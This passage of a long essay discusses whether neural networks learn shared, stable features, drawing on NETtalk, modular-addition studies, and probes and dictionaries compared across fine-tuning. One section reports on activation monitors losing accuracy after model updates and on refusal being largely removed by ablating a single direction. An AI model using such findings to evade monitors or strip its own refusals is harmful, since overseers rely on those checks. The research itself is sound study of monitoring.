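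Their method gives both networks the same *m* inputs and computes, within each network, the straight-line distance between the hidden patterns for every pair of inputs. This produces two lists of $m(m-1)/2$ distances. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the patterns for inputs *i* and *j* in one network and $e_{ij}$ is the distance in the other, the similarity of the networks is the correlation between the lists:

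$$r = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)(e_{ij}-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)^2\,\sum_{i<j}(e_{ij}-\bar e)^2}}$$

where $\bar d$ and $\bar e$ are the average distances. For the 79 averages in NETtalk's tree, each list would have 3,081 entries. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the patterns in a network leaves *r* unchanged, as does stretching them all by the same factor. The three two-unit networks above therefore have a similarity of exactly 1.

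Take a network that ignores voicing. It gives /b/ and /p/ one pattern, (0.79, 0.50), and /z/ and /s/ another, (0.21, 0.50).

| Pair | Distance in the original network | Distance in the network without voicing |
|---|---|---|
| /b/ and /p/ | 0.58 | 0 |
| /b/ and /z/ | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| /b/ and /s/ | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| /p/ and /z/ | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| /p/ and /s/ | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| /z/ and /s/ | 0.58 | 0 |

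These lists have a correlation of 0.5, even though one network lacks a feature that the other has. Two networks can therefore differ greatly and still be moderately correlated, so it helps to know what score to expect when a feature is missing.

Laakso and Cottrell tried the measure on networks that sorted colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The inputs came from measurements of the light at different wavelengths. In the first experiment each network had three hidden units, and they presented the samples in four formats: as decimals, as binary digits, as bumps of activity spread over several units, or as the sample's number in a list ordered by colour. They trained five networks from different starting weights on each format.

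Correlations between networks trained on the same format were above 0.87. Those between networks trained on different formats were above 0.8, except that networks trained on list numbers agreed somewhat less with the rest. The researchers compared the formats to the sense organs of different species and took the result to show that different species can represent colours in similar ways. But some of the agreement was already in the inputs. The inputs' own tables of distances were almost identical for the decimal and bump formats, and the table for the binary format correlated with both at about 0.6.

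The second experiment used only decimals and list numbers, and varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two units failed to learn. In networks with three to ten, the hidden distances had an average correlation of 0.93 with those in networks of other sizes trained on the same format. These networks hadn't simply copied the arrangement of their inputs, because their hidden distances correlated with the input distances at only 0.23 for decimals and 0.33 for list numbers.

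Between the two formats, however, the correlation was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason. If they were right, longer training might have raised the correlation, but as it stands this experiment doesn't support their claim about different species. It also counts against Verschure's explanation that the NETtalk trees matched because identical targets force networks into the same arrangement. These networks had identical targets, but their arrangements differed when their inputs did.

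The correlation of 0.93 is strong evidence that starting weights make little difference on this task, but weaker evidence that the networks share an understanding of colour. Two networks would have a correlation of 1 if each gave all the reds one pattern, all the yellows another, and so on, with the five patterns equally far apart, but they would share only the labels they had learned. Correlating the distances among reds alone, and then among greens alone, would show whether the networks also agreed on finer distinctions.

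### Fodor and Lepore's objection

Laakso and Cottrell designed the measure to answer an objection to Churchland's theory that two concepts are similar if they occupy nearby positions in an activity space. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that this makes sense only within a single space. One person's concept of a dog and another's are positions in different spaces, because no two brains have the same cells. We could say that the positions correspond only if we already knew that the dimensions of the two spaces had the same meaning, but sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. The argument implies that two NETtalks with no matching units can't share any content.

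They also thought that Churchland's view made the meaning of each of a person's thoughts depend on the meanings of all the others. They considered this intolerable because it would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible.

Laakso and Cottrell accepted that a pattern's meaning depends on its relations to other patterns, but denied that this prevents comparison. On their account, points in two spaces represent the same thing if their distances to the other points in their own spaces match. This comparison doesn't require matching up the dimensions or knowing what they mean, and the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

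This reply rebuts the claim that different units rule out shared content. But relations between patterns don't fully determine what each pattern stands for. The "Units exchanged" column in the consonant table also shows what the original network would produce if /p/ and /z/ traded patterns. The distances are the same either way, so we can't use them to identify which point is /p/. Laakso and Cottrell avoid the problem by labelling each pattern with the input that caused it. Fodor and Lepore could fairly answer that the labels then partly determine what each pattern stands for, which the relations were meant to do.

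The labels are not a problem for Dreyfus's question. He asked whether training leads networks that receive the same inputs to organise them in the same way.

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they test a model against brain recordings. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, noted that these tests usually require matching each unit of the model to a recorded cell or patch of tissue. Comparing tables of distances removes that requirement, and the method has become popular in neuroscience, psychology and AI.

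### Networks that add on a clock face

English pronunciation is hard to use for this question because it has no complete theory to compare a network with, and NETtalk made mistakes. Researchers now often use modular addition, in which totals wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In most of these studies the "clock" has 59 numbers, which gives 3,481 possible pairs to add. Small networks can learn to add every pair correctly, including pairs that the researchers left out of training.

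Many trained networks place the numbers on a circle. Their internal code for the number *a* contains the coordinates

$$\big(\cos(wa),\ \sin(wa)\big), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *k* = 1 the numbers go round in their usual order. With other values, neighbours on the circle are numbers that differ by some fixed step.

Neel Nanda and colleagues examined one such network and described a procedure now known as the Clock, which adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. Computing that position from the coordinates of the two numbers requires multiplication, because $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$.

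Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described another procedure. The Pizza averages the two points, so it works inside the circle. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling this angle gives 30°, which is again the position of 1. The midpoint between 12 and 1 also lies at 15°, so 12 + 1 gives the same answer. But the midpoint for 12 and 1 is 0.97 of the way from the centre to the edge, while the midpoint for 10 and 3 is only 0.26 of the way, so the signal is weaker. The score that each procedure gives to a possible answer *c* reflects this:

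$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Both scores are highest when *c* is the right answer, but the Pizza's also depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. The Pizza fails when *a* and *b* are opposite each other on the clock, because their midpoint is then the centre whatever their sum is. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. When the researchers kept just one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

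Whether a network used the Clock or the Pizza depended mainly on its attention, the component that controls how much information each position in the input receives from the others. Networks with constant attention tended to use the Pizza, and those with ordinary, trainable attention tended to use the Clock. By a strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer networks had circular codes, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

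Zhong and colleagues concluded that even a simple problem can have surprisingly diverse solutions. Their Clock and Pizza networks both performed the task perfectly using different features, but this gives Dreyfus only limited support, because he asked about networks of one design and the contrast came largely from changing the design. The networks without circles are better evidence for him, although those runs also varied in attention and often in size, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

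### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one procedure. They named it after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a calculation with a large number into calculations with its factors. For example, suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 satisfies both.

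A network can do something similar without exact remainders. On a 12-hour clock with frequency 1, the neighbours of 8 are 7 and 9. With frequency 5, the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7, so the neighbours of 8 are 3 and 1. If one group of units indicates that the answer is near 8 on the first circle, and another that it is near 8 on the second, only 8 fits both well. McCracken and colleagues call each set of neighbours an approximate coset (a coset is a set of numbers that share a remainder).

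With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.87. When the scores from the second circle, frequency 5, are added, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answers score 1. McCracken and colleagues proved that, for units of this kind with randomly chosen frequencies, the number of frequencies needed for a good margin between right and wrong answers grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock.

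To test the account, they fitted a simple formula to the total input of each first-layer unit:

$$\cos(wa + \varphi) + \cos(wb + \varphi')$$

Here $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ shift the two waves to the left or right. Replacing the units with their fitted formulas left the networks accurate across a wide range of designs and training settings. In networks with attention, the later layers also needed waves in $a+b$, so the formula doesn't describe every layer.

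The procedure leaves the choice of frequencies open, and different networks learned different ones. Similarly, two people can use the same method to check their arithmetic by comparing remainders, with one dividing by 9 and the other by 11. The networks disagree under Dreyfus's stricter wording, which requires that the same higher-order features be detectable in every network, but agree under his looser wording, which requires that they abstract equivalent invariances.

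The looser reading has content because a network could add correctly without fitting it. It could have stored the sums in units that didn't follow waves, and replacing those units with waves would have ruined its answers. The domain also influenced the frequencies. On a clock of 66 numbers, networks tended to use frequencies that divide 66 exactly, for which the approximate cosets become exact. A clock of 59 has no such frequencies, because 59 is prime.

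Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined whether Clock and Pizza networks really differ inside. They grouped the first-layer units by frequency and studied each group as a whole. If every unit in a group has equal shifts for *a* and *b*, its total input is

$$\cos\varphi\,\big(\cos wa + \cos wb\big) - \sin\varphi\,\big(\sin wa + \sin wb\big)$$

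Each unit is then a different mixture of the same two quantities, the coordinates of the sum of the two points. The group's activity therefore fills a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the shifts for *a* and *b* are independent, the activity varies in four dimensions and forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

They applied this to two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had made public, labelled Clock and Pizza. In both, two principal components accounted for over 99% of the variance, and the activity formed the same disc. They also compared hundreds of networks by recording which pair of numbers activated each unit most. On their measure of the difference between two distributions, the Clock and Pizza designs were 0.02 apart, and both were about 0.1 from a plainer design that adds the codes for the two numbers.

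Clock networks thus appear to begin with the step that was supposed to distinguish Pizza networks from them. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain, since their tests concerned how the final scores depended on the inputs, whereas the discs are in the first hidden layer. But the networks share so much of the calculation that "two different algorithms" is too strong a description.

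Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared the networks by topology, as Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) had suggested for brain recordings in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*. Topology ignores exact distances and keeps properties such as the number of holes in a shape. A disc has none, a circle has one, and a torus has two independent loops around an enclosed space. The team counted holes in networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 sets of starting weights for each kind. The first layers of the Clock, Pizza and plain designs mostly formed discs, and the later layers formed discs or circles.

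A design that received the codes side by side formed a torus instead. The researchers still counted this as agreement, because flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc. But the flattening puts the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) on the same spot, although they are separate on the torus and have different sums. Treating the two shapes as equivalent therefore requires a looser definition of agreement than the results for a single design do.

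Networks of the same design agree to an impressive degree, and their correct answers alone don't explain it. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that a well-known theory of how networks separate categories predicts that the 59 answers will spread over 58 dimensions. Studies of modular addition have instead repeatedly found two-dimensional circles, both in the codes for the inputs and in the weights for the answers. On a circle, adding 1 always moves you one step round, but a network could get every sum right without representing this regularity. Many networks in the experiments of Zhong and colleagues had no circles, which is a reason not to call the pattern universal.

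Modular addition therefore gives a better reply to Dreyfus than NETtalk could. Networks with different starting weights can find the same structure, and we can define it from the numbers without mentioning the answers. But people define modular addition, like kinship, by exact rules, so it should be among the easiest domains in which to find a theory. We can't tell from this result whether everyday skills have one.

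### Whether large models converge

The universality hypothesis is the idea that networks with related tasks arrive at similar internal solutions, whatever their designs and starting weights. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed an ambitious version for large models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argued that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even when trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. Since these models have different numbers of units and no common axes, the natural way to test this is to compare distances or nearest neighbours within each model's representations.

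Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that if small networks learned unrelated procedures for a single simple task, a language model might contain many unrelated procedures for the same task at once, and researchers would have little hope of finding common patterns. The discs they describe remove one apparent counterexample to universality. They acknowledge that their work covers only modular addition, so it gives no direct evidence that large models converge.

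Large models could also appear to agree while detecting different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed that comparing tables of distances can lead to mistaken conclusions about mechanism. For example, if every horse picture in a test has a watermark and no other picture does, a network that detects horses and a network that detects watermarks can produce identical tables. The researchers proposed that such mistakes explain contradictory findings about whether image networks resemble the primate visual system.

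Language models are especially prone to this problem because developers train them on overlapping collections of web text, so the models can pick up the same accidental features. Agreement between an image model and a text model is more persuasive, since a written description of a photograph usually doesn't mention its watermark. Even then, a similarity score averages over all the inputs in the test. The network without voicing scored 0.5 when voicing was one of only two features. In a model with thousands of features, one could be missing and the score would barely change.

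## Whether features survive when the network is corrected

A network's weights differ from those of other networks, and every correction changes them. The 1988 argument of Dreyfus and Dreyfus relies on this fact. Hubert Dreyfus withdrew the argument because it was circular, but it also has other weaknesses, and researchers can now measure how much a correction changes the network.

### The argument from correction

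The argument takes up only a few sentences of the 1988 paper. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. Each unit of a trained network detects some set of input patterns, and we can treat that set as the feature the unit stands for.
2. Suppose a teacher adds one more association, for an input to which the network has been giving a different output.
3. Once the network has learned it, at least some of the units detect different sets of patterns, so we have to reinterpret them.
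4. An invariant feature of the domain does not change because a network has learned something.
5. So the features that those units picked out before the correction were not invariant features of the domain.

The paper leaves the fourth step unstated, but the conclusion needs it.

For example, the three-input unit with weights 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5 fires when the first input is on or both of the others are. Suppose the teacher says it should stay off for the pattern 0-1-1, which gives it a total of 2. A learning rule like NETtalk's leaves the first weight unchanged, because the first input was off, and lowers the other two equally. If we keep the threshold at 1.5 for simplicity, lowering both weights to 0.7 is enough.

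| Pattern | Total before | Total after | Fires before? | Fires after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-0-0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0-0-1 | 1 | 0.7 | no | no |
| 0-1-0 | 1 | 0.7 | no | no |
| 0-1-1 | 2 | 1.4 | yes | no |
| 1-0-0 | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 1-0-1 | 3 | 2.7 | yes | yes |
| 1-1-0 | 3 | 2.7 | yes | yes |
| 1-1-1 | 4 | 3.4 | yes | yes |

The unit now fires exactly when the first input is on. Its response changed on only one of the eight input patterns, but its description changed from "first input, or both others" to "first input". If the inputs are committee votes and the first is the chair's, two ordinary members could previously carry a motion against the chair, and now the chair decides alone. The argument is most persuasive here, because a small change in what the unit detects has produced a quite different rule.

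### What a correction has to change

Only the output unit that gave the wrong answer has to change. Suppose the three-input unit is a hidden unit, and a second hidden unit responds to the first input alone. An output unit with a threshold of 0.5 has a weight of 1 from the three-input unit and 0 from the other. Changing both weights to 0.4 corrects the mistake without changing either hidden unit. The output unit now receives 0.4 for 0-1-1 and stays off, while for any pattern with the first input on, it receives 0.8 and fires.

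Back-propagation would normally make the correction by adjusting the weights in both layers. But a small change to the weights of an on/off hidden unit can leave its response to every pattern the same, so the third step guarantees very little about hidden units.

The 1988 paper claimed only that "at least some of the nodes" would need a new interpretation. When Dreyfus restated the argument in 1992, he wrote that the weights and "the interpretation of its nodes would change", which seems to mean all of them. The earlier wording is more accurate, but it leaves open the possibility that the unchanged nodes had found invariant features.

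The fifth step doesn't follow either. Whether a feature belongs to the domain depends on the domain, and a unit can start or stop detecting a real feature. The correction brought the unit closer to the committee's actual rule if the chair decides every motion, but took it further away if two votes were enough and the teacher made a mistake. The unit changes in the same way in both cases, so the change doesn't show which feature is real. It does show that the unit's feature depended on the examples the network had seen so far. Dreyfus's restatement makes roughly this more modest claim, that the features would depend on what the network had learned and not on the domain alone.

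The first step identifies a feature with the exact set of inputs that a unit detects, so even a small change in the set produces a new feature. In a network with graded units, changing one weight slightly alters a unit's activity for every input that uses the connection, so NETtalk would have had new features after almost every word of its training. On Churchland's view, a concept is a region of the activity space, and it can remain the same concept when its boundary moves a little. A child who learns that whales are not fish removes a few animals from a category, but we wouldn't say that the child had no concept of a fish before then.

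Churchland's view is closer to how people normally count concepts, but it needs a limit on how much a concept can change and still count as the same one. A long series of small shifts can turn a detector of one thing into a detector of something unrelated, without any one shift marking where the concept changed. Researchers therefore need to measure how far features move under a given amount of training.

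### Damage to NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg added a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to every weight in a trained NETtalk. This changed the weights by 0.25 on average, which is a lot for weights whose average size was 0.8, but it had little effect on performance. As the changes got larger, performance declined gradually.

We can estimate how this damage affected the hidden units. For any window of text, exactly seven input units are on, so a hidden unit's total input depends on seven weights and a threshold. The damage adds a random number to each of these eight values, which typically raises or lowers the total by about 0.8. A hidden unit with a total of 0 would move from an activity of 0.5 to about 0.7 or 0.3. One with a total of 4 would hardly change, moving from 0.98 to between 0.96 and 0.99. By the exact standard, the damage would have given all 80 hidden units new features, yet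 the network read aloud about as well as before.

In a second test, they added random numbers of up to 1.2 in either direction, which was enough to harm performance, and then retrained the network. It recovered much faster than a new network had improved from the same level of performance. The damaged network must have kept something useful that its score didn't reflect. Because these tests measured pronunciation and not hidden activity, they can't show whether the retrained network returned to its old features or found others nearby.

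Correction also differs from random damage because it pushes the weights in a particular direction. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that the best way to teach NETtalk new words was to alternate them with old ones. The Dreyfus brothers imagined teaching a network a single extra association, but how much this disturbs the network may depend on what else it is trained on alongside that association.

### Old probes on updated models

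Developers of language models usually take a base model, which has learned to predict text, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Fine-tuning might turn the base model into a chat model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. In the terms of the 1988 argument, it teaches the network thousands of new associations at once.

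One way to test whether a feature survives an update is to train a linear probe for it before the update and apply the same probe afterwards. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran this test 2,520 times, using two language models, six layers, and probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

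Some of the updates only rounded the model's weights to save memory. This is close to what Sejnowski and Rosenberg did to NETtalk, and one of the methods leaves four bits per weight, the precision they estimated NETtalk needed. Depending on the rounding method, 1% to 3% of the probes lost 0.05 or more, compared with 43% to 54% after fine-tuning.

The updated models usually still encoded the distinction, but in a different direction. New probes that Duan trained on them recovered most of the lost accuracy. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activity with the old, without any labelled examples, repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. This would not have worked if fine-tuning had destroyed the features.

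How well a probe survived depended heavily on its subject. Probes for personal information got much worse in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse. Retraining a behaviour did not always spoil the probe for it. Fine-tuning a model on safety left the refusal probes fairly stable, while fine-tuning it to remove personal information did the most harm to the probes for personal information.

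A second study found almost no loss. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate safe from unsafe requests. Some safe requests, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), contained alarming words. Tsatsos then tested each probe on two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other had learned from reasoning written out by a stronger model.

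The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors. Yet the probes' scores, which had been between 0.88 and 0.93, changed by no more than 0.03, and several improved. Directions unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts.

A direction can turn without harming a probe because the probe measures differences only along its own direction. Suppose the difference between the average safe and unsafe patterns is (2, 0) in the base model and (2, 1.15) in the successor. The difference has turned by 30°, but a probe that uses only the first number still measures a gap of 2. If the turn had shortened the gap along the first number, the probe would have separated the two groups less well. In the models that had learned from a stronger one, Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation. That is more than the angles alone would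 predict, which suggests that part of the turning did not harm the probes.

The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Of Duan's probes, the refusal probes survived best, and they used the same collection of requests as Tsatsos's. A distinction that a model represents strongly may be easier to find again. Tsatsos also picked the best layer for each probe, while Duan tested all six layers, including some where the probes were probably already weaker.

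Survival also doesn't show that a feature is labeled correctly. On a different set of requests, Tsatsos's probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless ones that sounded dangerous. The feature that survived fine-tuning may have partly represented whether a request sounded harmful.

### Old dictionaries on updated models

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can test thousands of distinctions at once, rather than one at a time like a probe. Researchers train the dictionary on a base model and then check how well it rebuilds the chat model's activity. Tsatsos recounts that Kissane and colleagues did this in 2024. A dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. The base dictionary for an early version of Google's Gemma fit the chat model poorly.

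In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared the base and chat versions of six models. The base models' dictionaries were only 7% to 8% worse at rebuilding the activity of the chat models, and most of that loss came from using chat text instead of ordinary web text. But a dictionary can fit both versions equally well while using different entries for each. On the 13% to 17% of words and word fragments where the two versions' activity differed most, only 10% to 50% of the entries active in either version were active in both.

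Refusal was the clearest case. For both the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 entries that harmful requests activated most strongly relative to harmless ones. The two lists shared only five entries. When they combined the chat model's 64 entries into a single direction and removed it from that model's activity, the model's rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base model's entries instead lowered the chat model's rate only to about 70%.

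Galichin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly puts existing features to new uses. This conclusion depends on what counts as the same feature. They identified a feature by its direction, which their method held fixed. Dreyfus and Dreyfus identified it by the inputs that activate it, and by their standard a direction that begins to respond to harmful requests has become a new feature.

The inputs matter more for deciding whether a network has a theory. A theory has to specify which properties of a situation determine the right response, and a direction that comes to stand for a different property has changed its meaning even if the direction itself stays the same. So *Feature Drift* supports the Dreyfus brothers more than its conclusion suggests, although the entries' meanings changed only partly and most of the measurements were on the words where the models differed most.

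*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) analyses what happens to a dictionary when the activity it describes gradually moves into new directions. A frozen dictionary fits worse and worse. Retraining it can restore the fit, but a restored fit does not guarantee that the individual features are the same as before.

Some kinds of training change features much less. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a small model as it learned to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. They trained one dictionary on the combined activity of the original model and its later versions, then used it to compare 13 stages of training. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the change was greatest near the output. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned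 layout, such as the start of a new step or the edge of a formula. The features that grew weaker included some for the people, objects and units in the problems.

Adding the strengthened features to the original model had nearly the same effect as the training. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% after training. When Du and colleagues ignored the format, accuracy changed only modestly. Most of what the model had learned at this stage was how to format its answers, which explains why so few features had to change. Over another 2,000 steps of training, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30% to 41%.

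Because Du and colleagues kept every direction fixed, a feature that changed direction would look like one entry weakening while others strengthened. But Tsatsos's measurements make large changes in direction unlikely for this kind of training. In models trained only by reinforcement learning, the activity for each request had almost the same direction as in the base model (a cosine of at least 0.9998). In models that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, the cosine was between 0.79 and 0.96.

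### Features that only look new

Fine-tuning might create features that the base model lacked, as well as give old features new uses. Comparing separate dictionaries for the two models is a poor way to look for new features, because dictionaries can differ even when the model is the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found so little overlap between dictionaries for a single unchanged model that they advised against treating any dictionary as a complete list of the features a model uses. A crosscoder avoids the need to match dictionaries by training one dictionary on both models together. Each entry has a single activity level but two directions, one for each model. If an entry's direction in the base model has zero length, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned chat model.

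In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a standard crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and found 3,176 features that seemed new in the chat model. Many of them were also in the base model, but the crosscoder's training method had hidden them there.

The cause is a penalty on the length of each direction, which keeps the dictionary sparse. Suppose that a feature has strength $a$ in one of the models, and that the crosscoder chooses a length $d$ for its direction by minimising the squared error plus the penalty:

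$$(a-d)^2 + \lambda d$$

The best choice is $d = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 in the chat model gets a length of 0.9. If the same feature has a strength of 0.1 in the base model, its length there is zero, so it seems to be new even though fine-tuning only made it stronger. Minder and colleagues identified a second cause, in which the crosscoder describes a shared concept with one entry for the chat model and a different combination of entries for the base model.

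They then used a crosscoder that limits the number of active entries instead of penalising length. Fewer features looked new at first, but more of them were actually specific to the chat model. These included features for false information, personal questions put to the model, and several reasons to refuse a request. Fine-tuning seems to create some features, but a simple count of entries greatly overstated how many.

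Other work suggests that crosscoders can also err in the opposite direction. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders favour features that both models share, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders miss subtle changes from fine-tuning on a narrow task. An exact percentage of new or surviving features therefore deserves little weight.

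Fine-tuning can also weaken features. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* found that fine-tuning a model for reasoning put shared features to new uses and suppressed some that only the base model had. According to *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, most methods that fine-tune a whole model make it significantly worse at recognising concepts from other tasks. The paper proposes keeping the model's features close to their original values during fine-tuning. Like alternating new words with old ones in NETtalk, this is a way to correct a network while protecting what it already does well.

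### Features during the first training

Features change much faster during a model's original training, when it is wrong about almost everything, than during fine-tuning, which starts with a competent network. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries at seven points in the training of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They counted features from consecutive points as the same if their activity over 20,000 positions in a text had a correlation of at least 0.5. By this test, the three-input unit would count as the same feature before and after its correction, because its responses before and after have a correlation of 0.77 over the eight patterns.

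Features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. About 50 features in each model lasted through most of training. Between 59% and 73% of these were already present after the first 1%, when the models still predicted text badly. About a third were weakly active before training began, so the random starting weights contributed to them.

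Stecher and colleagues removed all the lasting features at once to see how much the models relied on them. In the smaller model, this raised prediction error by 0.90. Removing a similar number of equally broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57, though the margins of error on these two figures are wide and overlap. Removing narrow features barely changed it. In the larger model, the gap was clearer, with an increase of 0.52 for the lasting features and 0.14 for the broad but less persistent ones.

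These results are the best evidence that some features can survive a very large number of corrections, but a theory of English would not include all of those features. The lasting features that mattered most for prediction tracked the boundaries between bytes, the units in which computers store text. Others responded to parts of words or to the structure of a discussion. Some of the apparent turnover may come from the dictionaries, since even two dictionaries for the same stage of training would differ.

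The inputs that a lasting feature responded to settled early, but its direction kept changing for most of the training. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the directions in the final models with those from the end of the first 1% of training, prediction suffered about as much as if they had removed the features entirely. The later layers had evidently come to depend on the new directions. These features survived by Dreyfus and Dreyfus's standard, because they responded to much the same inputs, but a probe trained early on would have missed them later. *Feature Drift* instead reported fixed directions that came to respond to new inputs. A claim that a feature is stable should therefore specify whether its inputs or its direction stayed the same.

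The weights that turn a model's final activity into predicted words change too. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that a dictionary trained on the final version of these weights in Pythia-160M did not fit the early versions.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked at a specific skill, making verbs agree with their subjects. Pythia-1B went from guessing to over 90% accuracy between its first 128 million and 4 billion words and word fragments of training. They trained a crosscoder on three stages of the model and estimated how much each feature contributed to the skill at each stage:

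| What the feature seems to detect | After 1 billion | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending *-ists* | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| The noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Each row shows how one feature's influence was divided among the three stages, so the rows can't be used to compare how much influence different features had. Over time, detectors of particular word endings gave way to features for broader grammatical classes. This is roughly what we would expect if the model were moving towards a theory of grammar, although Bayazit and colleagues selected the features that mattered most and named them from the text that activated them.

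In another model, OLMo-1B, accuracy on the task mostly levelled off after 33 billion words and word fragments, but its internal activity kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. Features can therefore keep changing after performance on a task has become steady. The model was still learning from all its other text, and corrections to one skill can alter features that another skill uses. NETtalk had only one task, so its builders had less reason to worry about this.

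### Neurons whose responses drift

Animals keep learning throughout their lives, and single neurons can change what they respond to while behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. In 2017 Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported on mice that had learned to navigate a virtual maze. Over several weeks, many neurons in the parietal cortex came to respond to different parts of the task, although the mice still performed it well.

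In 2021, Carl Schoonover and colleagues ran a test on a mouse's brain similar to Duan's on language models. They trained a linear classifier to identify smells from activity in the mouse's olfactory cortex. After 32 days, the same classifier's accuracy was close to chance.

Neuroscientists disagree about what, if anything, stays fixed. The joint activity of many neurons may keep its structure while individual neurons change roles. Juan Gallego and colleagues found support for this in 2020, in recordings of monkeys that performed the same reaching task for up to two years. Decoders that read individual neurons got much worse over time, but the main patterns of joint activity remained stable once the researchers aligned them. Some of the change came from the recording rather than the brain, because the electrodes did not record the same neurons throughout. Small changes in an animal's behaviour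 can also look like drift.

The mice in the maze already knew the task, so correcting mistakes is unlikely to be the only cause of drift. Their skill evidently didn't require each neuron to keep representing the same feature. If the structure of the neurons' joint activity lasts, that would fit Sejnowski and Rosenberg's suggestion that the invariant properties of a brain belong to groups of cells.

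## Whether a network with the true theory would need no correction

Hubert Dreyfus withdrew the argument from correction because he had found a logical flaw in it, not because anyone had measured how far features move. The argument starts with a trained network that gives a wrong response. But as Dreyfus wrote in 1992, a network that had abstracted the theory of its domain "would have converged on the correct features". It would then have given no more wrong responses for its teacher to correct.

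### Where the circle lies

An argument begs the question when one of its premises is acceptable only to someone who already accepts the conclusion. Here the conclusion is that trained networks don't pick out features of the domain, and the premise is that a trained network will sooner or later make another mistake. A rationalist who thinks some network has found the theory expects no further mistakes from it, so he or she has no reason to grant the premise.

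| | The network makes another mistake | The network makes no more mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| It has the true theory | Impossible, if Dreyfus is right | The argument can't start |
| It lacks the true theory | The argument starts, but the mistake has already settled the matter | The argument can't start |

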